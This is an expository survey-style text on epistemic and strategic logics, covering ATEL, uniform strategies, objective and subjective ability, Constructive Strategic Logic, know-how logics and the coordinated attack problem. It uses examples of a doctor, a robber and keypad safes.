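### Finding implementations by computer

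Finding an implementation by hand can be difficult because agents may learn things in unexpected ways. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) describes a partly automatic method and applies it to anonymous broadcast. The designer replaces each knowledge test with a variable, proposes a condition on the agent's local state to set the variable's value, and uses a model checker to check whether the variable always agrees with the test. If it does not, the model checker can produce a counterexample that helps the designer improve the condition.

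Huang and van der Meyden extended the model checker MCK to create the first practical tool that finds the conditions itself. The tool requires that a program's tests be about the present and that its agents know the time, so each program has exactly one implementation. The 2013 version accepted only programs that end after a fixed number of steps, because an agent with perfect recall that runs forever may need unlimited memory.

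In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used MCK to look for faster consensus protocols. They required all working agents to decide on a value at the same moment, which takes common knowledge that some agent started with that value. (Strictly, the program tests for common belief among the working agents, since an agent may not know whether it is one of them.)

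The FloodSet protocol has n agents, up to t of which may crash. In every round, each agent sends all the values it has seen to all the others. After t + 1 rounds, the agents choose the lowest value they have seen. Checking the protocol with MCK showed that this is sometimes later than necessary. With three agents, two of which may crash, two rounds are enough instead of three.

The reason is that one working agent can have a value that another lacks only if a different agent has crashed in each round so far. After n − 1 such rounds, only one agent would still be working, so no disagreement would be possible. MCK could check only small numbers of agents, but Alpturer and colleagues then proved that n − 1 rounds are enough for any n, provided that t is at least n − 1. In a version where agents also count the messages they receive, checking with MCK revealed another shortcut. An agent that receives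 only its own message knows that all the others have crashed, so it can decide immediately.

### Implementation as a formula

*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) expresses the definition of implementation as a formula that a model checker can evaluate. The candidate programs are all the joint strategies in which each agent chooses based only on its current observation. Normally each candidate has its own set of runs, but the paper combines the candidates into one large system, in which every state also records the strategy each agent is using.

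In this large system an agent may not know which strategies are in use, so K_i φ would also take in runs of other candidates. Huang and van der Meyden therefore translate each test φ into a formula φ* that keeps the strategies fixed. The translation of K_i ψ is true if ψ* holds at every point where i has the same local state as now and all agents have the same strategies as now. Let did_i(α) be true just after i does α. The formula is then

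imp = D_σ ⋀ (φ* ↔ ∃X did_i(α))

Here D_σ means "at every point where all agents use their current strategies", and the conjunction ⋀ covers every instruction "if φ then do α" of every agent i. The formula therefore requires each test to be true exactly when the strategies allow the corresponding action. It is true at a point if and only if the strategies in use there implement the program.

A knowledge-based program has an implementation if imp is true somewhere in the large system. All its implementations have a property ψ if imp → ψ* is true everywhere. For the doctor without memory, imp is true only where her strategy is to test at the bedside. A model checker could confirm that every implementation avoids harming the patient but none guarantees a cure.

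Both questions are in the complexity class PSPACE, so an algorithm can answer them using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and the formulas, though its running time may grow exponentially. Fagin and colleagues had already established the complexity of deciding whether an implementation exists in a finite model. Huang and van der Meyden added the result about checking a property of all implementations.

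The translation does not cover tests for common knowledge. Common knowledge depends on chains of points, and the logic's common-knowledge operator does not ensure that the strategies stay fixed at every step of a chain, as they would have to. The formula imp therefore cannot handle the consensus program for simultaneous decisions. MCK's synthesis tool can, because it evaluates the tests in the system it is constructing, where all the runs follow the same program.

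## Ability under partial observation: strategies an agent can carry out

An ordinary program can test only the agent's local state, but a strategy in ATEL can depend on the whole state of the system. ATEL therefore counts the doctor as able to cure her patient at once, even though she does not know the disease. Logicians have fixed this by restricting which strategies count, but they have proposed several restrictions, and what the doctor can do depends on which one is used.

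### ATL and epistemic logic side by side

In ATEL, van der Hoek and Wooldridge let formulas nest ability modalities and the operators K, E and C in any order, and each operator keeps the truth clause it had in its original logic.

The combined language can express requirements that neither logic could express alone:

- K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ: if a knows φ, then a can make sure that b eventually knows it. In other words, a can tell b.
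- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ → K_b φ: a can make sure that b eventually knows φ only if b knows it already. In other words, a cannot tell b anything new.
- C_A φ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F ψ: if φ is common knowledge in group A, then the group can bring about ψ.

The first formula cannot hold for every fact φ, so a designer has to choose which facts it should cover. Suppose φ is "the patient has disease A and the nurse does not know it". The doctor may know φ, but she cannot bring the nurse to know it, because the nurse would then know that the patient has disease A and also know that she does not know this, which is a contradiction.

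### A robber who cannot see the code

*Alternating-Time Logic with Imperfect Recall* (Schobbens, 2004) uses the example of a bank robber to show what goes wrong when a definition of ability ignores what the agent can observe. In Jamroga's version, a guard sets the code of a vault each morning. The code is one binary digit for simplicity, though a realistic one would have about 20. The robber arrives later and has one attempt.

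| State | Actions and where they lead |
|---|---|
| Start | guard sets 0 → Code0; guard sets 1 → Code1 |
| Code0 | robber tries 0 → Open; robber tries 1 → Alarm |
| Code1 | robber tries 0 → Alarm; robber tries 1 → Open |
| Open | no further change |
| Alarm | no further change |

The robber r cannot tell Code0 from Code1, but ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is still true at Start in ATEL. The definition allows the strategy "wait at Start, try 0 at Code0, try 1 at Code1", which opens the vault whatever the guard does.

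Adding a knowledge operator does not help. The robber can tell Start from every other state, so K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is also true at Start, which means that, according to ATEL, he knows he can open the vault.

Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, showed the same fault with a card game. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Two players get one card each, and the first may then trade his card for the one left over. If he holds the ace, he should keep it against the king and trade it against the queen. He cannot see the other player's card, but in ATEL his strategy may depend on it, so he counts as able to win every deal.

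The fault was also hard to fix in the original ATEL models, because they represented a choice as a set of possible next states, without a name. Trading an ace leads to different states depending on the opponent's card, so the model contained two unrelated choices, and nothing marked them as the same action. Jamroga therefore named the actions, as the latest version of ATL already did. This made it possible to require a player to choose the same action in situations he cannot tell apart.

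### Uniform strategies

A strategy that meets this requirement is called uniform. The exact definition depends on what the agent remembers:

- A memoryless strategy s assigns an action to each state. It is uniform for agent a if s(q) = s(q′) whenever q ~a q′.
- A perfect-recall strategy s assigns an action to each history. Two histories look the same to a, written h ≈a h′, if they have the same length and a cannot tell their states apart at any position. The strategy is uniform for a if s(h) = s(h′) whenever h ≈a h′.

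Game theorists use the same idea. An information set is a set of positions that a player cannot tell apart, and a player's strategy assigns one action to each information set.

The robber's strategy is not uniform, because it prescribes different actions at Code0 and Code1, which look the same to him. Memory does not help him, since the histories "Start, Code0" and "Start, Code1" also look the same. He therefore has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the vault from Start.

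The doctor has a choice of actions only at the bedside, in states A and B. Without memory, she therefore has three uniform strategies: always choose treat-A, always choose treat-B, or always test. With perfect recall she has many more, including testing first and then giving the matching treatment. When she returns to the bedside, her history is either "A, RA, A" or "B, RB, B". She can tell these apart by their second state, so she may act differently after each.

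In a joint strategy, each member's part has to be uniform for that member. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a card game in *Constructive Knowledge* that shows how much this requirement can rule out. Two robots, a and b, each get one card from a deck of ace, king and queen, and they win together if a ends up with the better card. Robot a may exchange its card for the one left over, and at the same moment robot b may change the usual ranking so that the queen beats the ace.

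In ATEL it is common knowledge before the deal that the robots can win, but they have no uniform joint strategy that guarantees a win. Suppose a holds the queen. If b holds the king, a must exchange the queen for the ace. If b holds the ace, a must keep the queen while b changes the rules. Robot a cannot see which card b holds, so any uniform strategy fails in one of these deals.

The robots could win every deal if they showed each other their cards. Some logics therefore require a group's strategy to be uniform only with respect to what its members would know if they pooled their information. Jamroga notes that groups in these logics behave like single agents. The usual definition instead assumes that members share no information unless the model contains actions for sharing it.

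### Four kinds of strategy and two tests of success

Schobbens distinguished four kinds of strategy, IR, Ir, iR and ir, by what the agent sees and remembers. I stands for perfect information and i for imperfect information, while R stands for perfect recall and r for no recall.

| Name | The agent chooses on the basis of | Must the strategy be uniform? |
|---|---|---|
| IR | all states so far | no |
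| Ir | the current state | no |
| iR | its observations so far | yes |
| ir | its current observation | yes |

Each kind gives ATL a different semantics. With perfect information, the truth clause is ATL's original one, using either IR or Ir strategies. With imperfect information, there are two possible clauses. Let γ stand for X φ, G φ or φ U ψ, and let out(q, s) be the set of paths that can occur when group A follows the joint strategy s from state q. Then:

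- Objective ability: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at q if A has a uniform joint strategy s such that γ holds on every path in out(q, s).
- Subjective ability: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at q if A has a uniform joint strategy s such that γ holds on every path in out(q′, s), for every state q′ that some member of A cannot tell apart from q.

Either clause can use iR or ir strategies. Subjective ability implies objective ability, because q is one of the states q′. For a single agent, subjective ability means that the same strategy works from every state the agent considers possible. For a group, it means that every member knows the joint strategy works.

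Bulling and Jamroga, in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, give two examples of agents that may have only objective ability: a rubbish-collecting robot that runs its manufacturer's program, and a Master's student who follows a supervisor's hint. Both can carry out a strategy that works, but might not have been able to find it themselves. Objective ability is therefore the natural choice when a designer picks the strategy, and subjective ability when the agent has to pick its own. Both notions are still in use. For example, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, analyse the computational complexity of checking each for memoryless strategies.

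A designer who uses objective ability must choose the model's starting state carefully. At state A, the formula tests a strategy only against disease A. To test it against both diseases, the designer can add an earlier state, Admission, where another agent chooses the patient's disease. Objective ability at Admission then requires a single strategy that works for both diseases, just as at Start it requires the robber to have one that works for both codes.

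### The doctor under each definition

The table shows which formulas are true at state A, where the patient has disease A and the doctor d has not yet tested.

| Formula | IR and Ir | iR and ir, objective | iR, subjective | ir, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨d⟩⟩X cured | true | true | false | false |
| ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured | true | true | true | false |
| ⟨⟨d⟩⟩X⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured | true | true | true | true |

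Requiring uniform strategies does not make the first formula false. The strategy "always give treat-A" is uniform and cures the patient in one step from state A, so the doctor has the objective ability. She also knows that she has it, because "always give treat-B" would work from state B. But her knowledge is only de dicto, because she knows that some strategy works without knowing de re which one does.

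Under the subjective clause, the same treatment would have to work from both A and B, so she cannot be sure of a cure in one step. With perfect recall she can be sure of an eventual cure by testing first, but without memory all three of her strategies fail. Either treatment harms the patient in one of the two states, and always testing never cures the patient.

The last formula is still true for the doctor without memory, because she can test, which takes her to RA or RB, and she can tell these two states apart. At RA, the memoryless strategy "return, and give treat-A at the bedside" is sure to work, as is the corresponding strategy with treat-B at RB. So after one step she will have a strategy that she knows will cure the patient.

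The formula ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured requires one strategy for the whole course of treatment, while ⟨⟨d⟩⟩X⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured lets d choose a new one after the first step. Once she has adopted the strategy "give treat-A at the bedside", she no longer needs to remember the test result, because her choice of strategy already reflects it.

Writing the result on a chart would have the same effect. Suppose the model has separate bedside states for "no result", "result A" and "result B", and the doctor can tell them apart by reading the chart. She can then test when there is no result and otherwise give the treatment that matches the result. This strategy is memoryless and uniform, so ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured becomes true.

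### Why a plan no longer breaks into steps

With perfect information, the following equivalence is true at every state of every model:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ

A group A can eventually reach φ exactly when φ is already true or A has a first move after which it can still reach φ. In symbols, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ. Similar equivalences hold for G ("always") and U ("until"). Logicians call them fixpoint laws because the operation on the right-hand side maps the set of states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true to itself. Model checkers for ATL use these laws to work out long-term abilities one step at a time, so checking is harder where the laws fail.

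The right-to-left direction of the law means that a group can combine a first move and a follow-up strategy into one strategy. This can fail under the subjective clause. For the memoryless doctor at state A, ⟨⟨d⟩⟩X⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured is true but ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured is false.

The robber example shows that it can also fail under the objective clause. The uniform strategy "always try 0" works at Code0, and "always try 1" works at Code1. So ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true at Start, although ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is false there, with or without recall. Jamroga and Ågotnes write that the robber has no strategy, but if he waits a moment "he will magically get one". Jamroga had noticed the same problem in his card game after introducing uniform strategies. The first player cannot guarantee a win before the deal, but he can after any deal.

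Under the subjective clause, a single agent with perfect recall can always combine the two parts. For each observation it could make after the first move, it has a follow-up strategy that works from every state that fits the observation. Since it remembers the observation, it can put these follow-ups into one strategy.

Even for this agent, the full law fails from right to left, because φ may be true without the agent knowing it. At state A, the patient has disease A, so sick-A is true. But the doctor considers state B possible, and no strategy leads from B to a state where sick-A is true. So ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F sick-A is false at A.

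The subjective modality can express knowledge by itself. The formula φ U φ is true on a path exactly when φ is true at the path's first state. Under the subjective clause, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ φ U φ therefore means that φ is true at every state that a considers possible, which is the definition of K_a φ.

The left-to-right direction of the law requires that a group following a successful strategy still have the ability after the first step. Under the objective clause it always does, because if a strategy works from the actual state, the rest of it works from whatever state comes next.

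Under the subjective clause, an agent can lose an ability by taking the first step of a strategy that works. At RA, the memoryless doctor can cure the patient by returning and then giving treat-A. But the only next state is A, where she again considers B possible, so ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured is false there.

Perfect recall does not always prevent this, even though the doctor remembers earlier states. In the original model she keeps the ability, but only because she can test again. Suppose the model has no test at the bedside and the doctor starts in the laboratory, at RA or RB. At RA she can cure the patient. At A, ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured is false even with perfect recall, because under the truth clause a new history begins at the state where the formula is evaluated. Her visit to RA is not part of that history, so B counts as possible again.

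A formula with nested modalities can therefore be false even though the agent has a good plan. In the original model with perfect recall, the doctor can test, return and treat, which cures the patient in exactly three steps. Yet ⟨⟨d⟩⟩X⟨⟨d⟩⟩X⟨⟨d⟩⟩X cured is false at A, because she is back at the bedside with an empty history when the third modality applies. Bulling and Jamroga call this kind of memory "almost perfect recall". Under what they call "truly perfect recall", an agent keeps its observations when it takes up a nested goal. A designer who nests these modalities has to decide which kind of recall the requirement is about.

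The two sides of the law can differ, so they describe distinct abilities. In *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus*, Bulling and Jamroga added explicit fixpoint operators to the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X, and showed that the resulting language can express abilities that ATL with imperfect information cannot.

### Which laws hold under which definition

A formula is valid if it is true at every state of every model. Bulling and Jamroga's comparison of the semantics shows that almost all of them have different sets of valid formulas. The table gives three laws that are valid in some of the semantics but not in others. The first two are the two directions of the fixpoint law for a single agent, with the second in the version without "φ ∨". In the third, Agt is the group of all agents.

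| Law | IR and Ir | iR, objective | ir, objective | iR, subjective | ir, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p → p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p | valid | valid | valid | fails | fails |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p | valid | fails | fails | valid | fails |
| ∃G p → ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩G p | valid | valid | fails | fails | fails |

According to the third law, if some course of events keeps p true forever, then all the agents together can bring it about. Bulling and Jamroga's counterexample for agents without memory is an absent-minded husband whose wife will be angry if he does not kiss her in the morning and suspicious if he kisses her more than once. He would avoid both by kissing her exactly once. But he cannot tell whether he has already kissed her, so a memoryless uniform strategy makes him kiss her either every time or never.

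Every formula that is valid with imperfect information is also valid with perfect information, because perfect information is the special case in which every agent can tell all states apart.

Second, every formula that is valid for memoryless strategies is also valid for strategies with perfect recall. To prove this, Bulling and Jamroga turn a model into a tree whose states are the histories of the original model. An agent's current state in the tree already includes everything it has observed, so memory gives it no advantage. A formula that fails in a model under perfect recall therefore also fails in that model's tree under memoryless strategies. For subjective ability, this tree would give agents too much information, because nested modalities discard past observations, so Bulling and Jamroga had to attach further trees in which an agent's history starts afresh.

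With perfect information, memory makes no difference to which ATL formulas are true. It can matter if the language also has formulas that require one strategy to achieve two goals, such as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F clean ∧ F delivered). Suppose a robot can either clean or deliver a parcel, and then returns to its starting state. If it remembers what it has done, it can do one job and then the other. A memoryless robot makes the same choice every time it returns to the start, so it never does the other job.

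Objective and subjective ability each satisfy a law that the other doesn't. The first law in the table holds only for objective ability. Another law holds only for subjective ability, with or without recall: if agent a knows that agent c has a move after which a can reach p in one more step, then a and c together can eventually reach p. This law fails for objective ability when a is the robber at Start and c is a bystander who can only wait.

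An agent with the subjective ability to do something always has the objective ability too, so objective ability is the weaker definition. But a law usually connects one ability with another, and switching from the subjective to the objective definition makes both its "if" part and its "then" part easier to satisfy. The law can therefore become true or stop being true. A designer who switches definitions cannot assume that earlier arguments about the system still hold, even if the agents still have every ability those arguments mention.

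## Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one works

The doctor knows that some uniform strategy would cure her patient in one step, but she doesn't know which one. She therefore has the objective ability to cure the patient but not the subjective ability. A designer who wants to specify exactly what she lacks needs finer distinctions than these two.

### Four levels of ability

Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability. Each level in the table implies those above it, and the example in the last column reaches that level but none of the stronger levels below it.

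| Level | What it requires at state q | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some behaviour succeeds | a strategy, uniform or not, works from q | the robber at Start, opening the vault |
| A uniform strategy succeeds | a uniform strategy works from q | the doctor at A, curing in one step, if disease B has no cure |
| The agent knows that one exists (de dicto) | for every state q′ that looks like q, some uniform strategy works from q′ | the doctor at A, curing in one step, in the original model |
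| The agent knows of one that it works (de re) | one uniform strategy works from every state q′ that looks like q | the doctor at RA, curing eventually |

Suppose disease B has no cure. The strategy "always give treat-A" still works from state A, but the doctor also considers state B possible, where no action cures the patient. She therefore does not know that she has a successful strategy.

For a goal that takes one step, the top two levels coincide. If some action succeeds at q, the agent has a uniform strategy of choosing that action in every situation that looks like q.

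The two kinds of knowledge differ only in the order of "for every state" and "some strategy". Philosophers draw the same distinction for other kinds of knowledge. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang 2016) describes how Hintikka wrote "I know that someone murdered b" as K∃x M(x, b) and "I know who murdered b" as ∃x K M(x, b). Hintikka added that a description of the person may not be enough. Someone who asks who gave the first speech learns little from the answer "the first speaker". Similarly, "give the right treatment" describes a successful strategy without telling the doctor what to do. It is not a uniform strategy, because it requires different actions at A and B.

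A designer may need to check these levels separately. Jamroga lists three possible requirements for robots sent into a burning house: that they can rescue everyone, that they know they can, and that they know how.

### Strategies an agent cannot recognise as successful

Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, object that uniform strategies do not capture what they were meant to capture, because an agent can follow a uniform strategy that achieves its goal without knowing that the strategy will succeed. For example, a doctor who gives everyone the treatment for disease A cures a patient who has that disease, but only by luck.

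To repair this, Duijf and Broersen write strategies as rules of the form "if you know c, do α". They then require the agent to know three things:

- at least one rule will always apply;
- it will always be able to follow the rules;
- following them guarantees the goal.

They prove that an agent that follows such rules and knows the first two things behaves as if it had a uniform strategy. Uniformity does not require the last condition. "Always give treat-A" meets the first two conditions at the bedside but fails the last.

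One reply, the usual defence of objective ability, is that a designer may choose the strategy for the agent. But to do so, the designer must know enough about the starting state. A programmer who does not know which disease the patient has cannot choose the right treatment any more than the doctor can.

The other reply is to accept the objection and build the missing knowledge into the logic. Subjective ability does this for one fixed kind of knowledge. Before 2007, logicians handled other kinds by adding ability modalities, with subscripts showing who identifies the strategy and how. Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to express all these cases by combining a few simple operators.

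### One strategy for a whole set of states

In Constructive Strategic Logic (CSL), formulas are true or false at sets of states as well as at single states. CSL also adds an operator for constructive knowledge, written 𝕂_a. The name comes from constructivism in mathematics, which holds that proving that something exists requires finding or constructing it.

Let Q be a non-empty set of states. The main clauses are:

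- A basic proposition p is true at Q if it is true at every state in Q.
- ¬φ is true at Q if φ is not true at Q.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at Q if group A has one uniform, memoryless joint strategy that guarantees γ from every state in Q.
- K_a φ is true at Q if φ is true separately at each state that a cannot tell apart from some state in Q.
- 𝕂_a φ is true at Q if φ is true at the set of all those states taken together.

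A formula is true at a single state q exactly when it is true at the set {q}. The goals inside γ are always evaluated at single states along the path.

At state A, 𝕂_d⟨⟨d⟩⟩X cured is false because no single strategy cures the patient from both A and B. K_d⟨⟨d⟩⟩X cured is true because it allows a different strategy for each state. 𝕂_d therefore expresses knowledge de re and K_d expresses knowledge de dicto, while ⟨⟨d⟩⟩X cured on its own means that a uniform strategy exists.

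Combining the operators gives further distinctions. Suppose a nurse n cannot tell RA from RB, but knows that the doctor can. At RA, K_n 𝕂_d⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured is true, because the nurse knows that the doctor knows how to cure the patient. But 𝕂_n 𝕂_d⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured is false, because it requires one memoryless strategy that works from both RA and RB. There is none, because from either state the doctor can only return to the bedside, where a uniform memoryless strategy gives the same treatment for both diseases.

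Constructive knowledge does not obey all the laws of ordinary knowledge. These four hold, where ⊥ is a formula that is always false:

- K: 𝕂_a(φ → ψ) → (𝕂_a φ → 𝕂_a ψ)
- D: ¬𝕂_a ⊥
- 4: 𝕂_a φ → 𝕂_a 𝕂_a φ
- 5: ¬𝕂_a φ → 𝕂_a ¬𝕂_a φ

Together they form the system KD45, which logicians often use for belief. It lacks the law T, 𝕂_a φ → φ, which requires whatever an agent knows to be true. The doctor's model gives a counterexample. At the set {A, B}, sick-A is not true, because it fails at B. By the clause for negation, ¬sick-A is then true at {A, B}, so 𝕂_d ¬sick-A is true at state A, even though the patient there has disease A.

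In CSL, 𝕂_a ¬φ is equivalent to ¬𝕂_a φ, so the formula means only that the doctor lacks constructive knowledge of sick-A, not that she believes her patient is free of disease A. For the same reason, 𝕂_a φ or 𝕂_a ¬φ is true for every φ, whereas a person can believe neither φ nor ¬φ. So although the operator satisfies the laws of belief, it is not a natural account of belief.

Jamroga and Ågotnes recover law T by forbidding formulas in which a negation follows 𝕂 directly or with only conjunctions in between. In the remaining formulas, if the part after 𝕂 is true at a set of states, it is also true at each state in the set, because a strategy that works from every state in the set works from each one. The restriction does not reduce expressive power, because a designer can write ¬𝕂_a φ instead of 𝕂_a ¬φ. But K and 5 are no longer formulas of the language, so the language still lacks the full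 system S5 of ordinary knowledge.

Ordinary knowledge is definable from constructive knowledge:

K_a φ ↔ 𝕂_a⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ φ U φ

As in the earlier definition of knowledge from subjective ability, φ U φ is true on a path exactly when φ is true at its start. The empty group has no choices to make, so the right-hand side evaluates φ separately at each state that agent a considers possible.

For a single agent, knowing how is also linked to rational choice. A strategy is dominated if, among the states the agent considers possible, another strategy succeeds from every state where the first does and from at least one more. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that, in finite models, an agent knows how to reach a goal exactly when it knows that every undominated strategy will reach it. When the doctor has one step to cure the patient, both treatments are undominated because each works from a state where the other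 fails, so choosing an undominated one does not guarantee the cure.

### "Knows how" as a single operator

Other logicians start from the phrase "knows how". Wang notes that many logics with explicit quantifiers and knowledge operators are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine which of their formulas are valid. He proposes combining "there is a way" and "the agent knows that it works" into one operator, which keeps the language simpler.

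In his logic of knowing how, Kh(ψ, φ) means that one fixed sequence of actions can be carried out from every state where ψ is true and always ends where φ is true. Write Uφ for "φ is true at every state". Three of the main axioms are:

- U(ψ → φ) → Kh(ψ, φ): if ψ already guarantees φ, doing nothing is enough.
- Kh(ψ, χ) ∧ Kh(χ, φ) → Kh(ψ, φ): the agent can join two plans.
- Kh(ψ, φ) → U Kh(ψ, φ): know-how does not depend on the current state.

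In the doctor example, Kh(sick-A, cured) and Kh(sick-B, cured) are both true, but Kh(sick-A ∨ sick-B, cured) is false because the plan must be a fixed sequence of actions. The doctor could test first, but her later actions could not depend on the result. The axiom for joining plans cannot be used to derive the third formula either, because testing brings her to RA or RB, and no single sequence cures the patient from both.

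The logicians Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao study know-how for groups. In the simplest case, H_A φ means that group A has one combination of actions that guarantees φ at the next step in every state the members cannot rule out by pooling their knowledge. Two characteristic axioms are:

- H_A φ → D_A H_A φ: if the group knows how, it has distributed knowledge that it does.
- H_A(φ → ψ) → (H_B φ → H_{A∪B} ψ), if A and B have no members in common: the groups can combine their know-how.

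The groups must not overlap because a shared member might have to perform two actions at once. For the same reason, an agent that knows how to achieve φ and knows how to achieve ψ may not know how to achieve both. For example, a robot may know how to clean and how to deliver a parcel, but be unable to do both in one step. With ordinary knowledge, by contrast, an agent that knows φ and knows ψ also knows "φ and ψ".

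*Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How*, by Wang, Wang and Wang (2022), applies "knowing how" to facts instead of actions. An agent knows how "α or β" is true only if it knows how α is true or knows how β is true. In the bedside example, the doctor knows that the patient has disease A or disease B but not which, and so doesn't know how "A or B" is true. CSL has the same law for "or", 𝕂_a(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ 𝕂_a φ ∨ 𝕂_a ψ, and both logics evaluate formulas at sets of states, but they treat negation differently. In inquisitive logic, ¬sick-A is true at {A, B} only if sick-A is false at both states, which avoids CSL's odd result.

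A single operator is convenient when the agent that knows the plan also carries it out. CSL represents the two roles separately, which matters most for groups.

### Who in a group knows the plan

Members of a group may find a plan in different ways. CSL has constructive versions of common, mutual and distributed knowledge, written ℂ, 𝔼 and 𝔻. They collect states using the same group relations as the ordinary operators C, E and D. For a group A and a goal γ, a designer can write:

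- ℂ_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ: the members have common knowledge of a plan that works.
- 𝔼_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ: every member knows of the same plan that it works. This is the group version of subjective ability.
- 𝔻_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ: the members could find a plan by pooling what they know.
- 𝕂_a⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ: agent a can find a plan for the whole group and act as its leader.
- 𝔻_B⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ: a group B of advisers can find a plan for A by pooling what they know.

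In the card game with two robots, suppose a holds the ace and b the queen. They win if a keeps its card and b leaves the ranking unchanged. Both know this, because the plan also wins in the other deal that each considers possible. But a cannot rule out that b holds the king. In that case b would consider it possible that a holds the queen, and keeping a queen against a king loses. So a does not know that b knows the plan works, and it is not common knowledge that the plan works.

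If robot a holds the queen and robot b the king, a cannot find a winning plan, for the reason given in the previous section. Robot b can find one, because it knows that a holds either the ace or the queen. They win in both cases if a keeps its card when it is the ace and exchanges it when it is the queen. Robot b can therefore lead, as long as it can tell a the plan.

Advisers need not take part in the plan. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that wants to start production but does not know the state of the market. It would fail in a bad economy. It can succeed when conditions favour small firms and, later, when a few large firms dominate, but each period requires a different kind of production. One expert recognises only the period of large firms, and another only a bad economy.

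In the period that favours small firms, neither expert can find the right strategy alone. Together they can, because each rules out one of the other two periods. In a bad economy, even their pooled knowledge is not enough for a complete plan. The company would have to wait and then produce, but it has no memory and all three periods look the same to it. The experts can still tell it to wait and then advise it again:

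𝔻_{1,2}⟨⟨c⟩⟩X 𝔻_{1,2}⟨⟨c⟩⟩F success

### A safe with three keypads

Finding a plan and carrying it out may require different groups of agents. Suppose a safe has a three-digit binary code and three keypads in separate rooms. Agents 1, 2 and 3 enter the first, second and third digits respectively, all at the same moment. The safe opens if all three digits are right, and otherwise an alarm sounds. The code is 101. Agent 1 has seen only the last two digits, agent 2 only the first, and agent 3 none.

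| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X open | false | agent 3 may enter the wrong digit |
| ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X open | true | entering 1, 0 and 1 opens the safe |
| C_{1,2,3}⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X open | true | whatever the code is, some plan works |
| 𝕂_1⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X open | false | agent 1 does not know what to enter itself |
| 𝕂_2⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X open | false | agent 2 does not know what to enter itself |
| 𝕂_3⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X open | false | agent 3 knows none of the digits |
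| 𝔻_{1,2}⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩X open | true | agents 1 and 2 together know the code |

It is common knowledge that a successful plan exists, but no agent can find one alone. Agents 1 and 2 can find one together, but they need agent 3 to carry it out.

How knowledge is distributed among the agents matters as well as how much they know. Suppose instead that each agent has seen only its own digit. No agent knows the code, and no two agents know it between them. But the plan "enter the digit you have seen" works for every code, so they can have common knowledge of how to open the safe.

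Duijf and Broersen make this point about uniform joint strategies in general. To carry one out, each member has to know its own part, but nobody has to know the whole. The members can know the whole plan between them without each knowing its own part. For example, if two agents each know only the other's part, neither knows what to do. Agents 1 and 2 are in this position until they talk. Once they have talked, agent 3 needs only the instruction "enter 1".

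### Coordinated attack

The instruction might not arrive. In the coordinated attack problem, also known as the two generals problem, two generals must attack an enemy together, but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Suppose they should both attack if the enemy is weak and both hold back if it is strong. Only general 1 can see which it is. If the enemy is weak, general 1 sends a message, so there are three possible situations:

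- Strong: the enemy is strong and there is no message.
- Lost: the enemy is weak, but the message does not arrive.
- Arrived: the enemy is weak and the message arrives.

General 1 cannot tell Lost from Arrived, and general 2 cannot tell Strong from Lost. In Arrived, the generals have mutual constructive knowledge of a plan in which general 1 attacks when the enemy is weak and general 2 attacks whether or not a message arrives. Both know that the enemy is weak, so both know that the plan will succeed today. The plan would be disastrous as a standing order, because general 2 would also attack when the enemy is strong.

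This plan does not meet the common knowledge requirement, because the chain of situations leads from Arrived through Lost to Strong, and no uniform joint strategy works in all three. Sending confirmations back and forth lengthens the chain but does not remove Strong from it.

The generals can never attack even if the only requirement is that nobody attacks a strong enemy or attacks alone. General 2 must hold back in Strong, and so also in Lost, which looks the same to General 2. General 1 must therefore hold back in Lost to avoid attacking alone, and so also in Arrived, which looks the same to General 1. General 2 must then hold back in Arrived too. This is an instance of the earlier result that simultaneous action requires common knowledge.

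Agents that do not communicate may also be unable to reach common knowledge. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) describes a human and an AI assistant with an alarm clock that does not show whether the alarm is on. One button turns the alarm off and another toggles it. The human knows which buttons they press but not whether the alarm was initially on. The AI sees whether the alarm is on but not which button the human presses.

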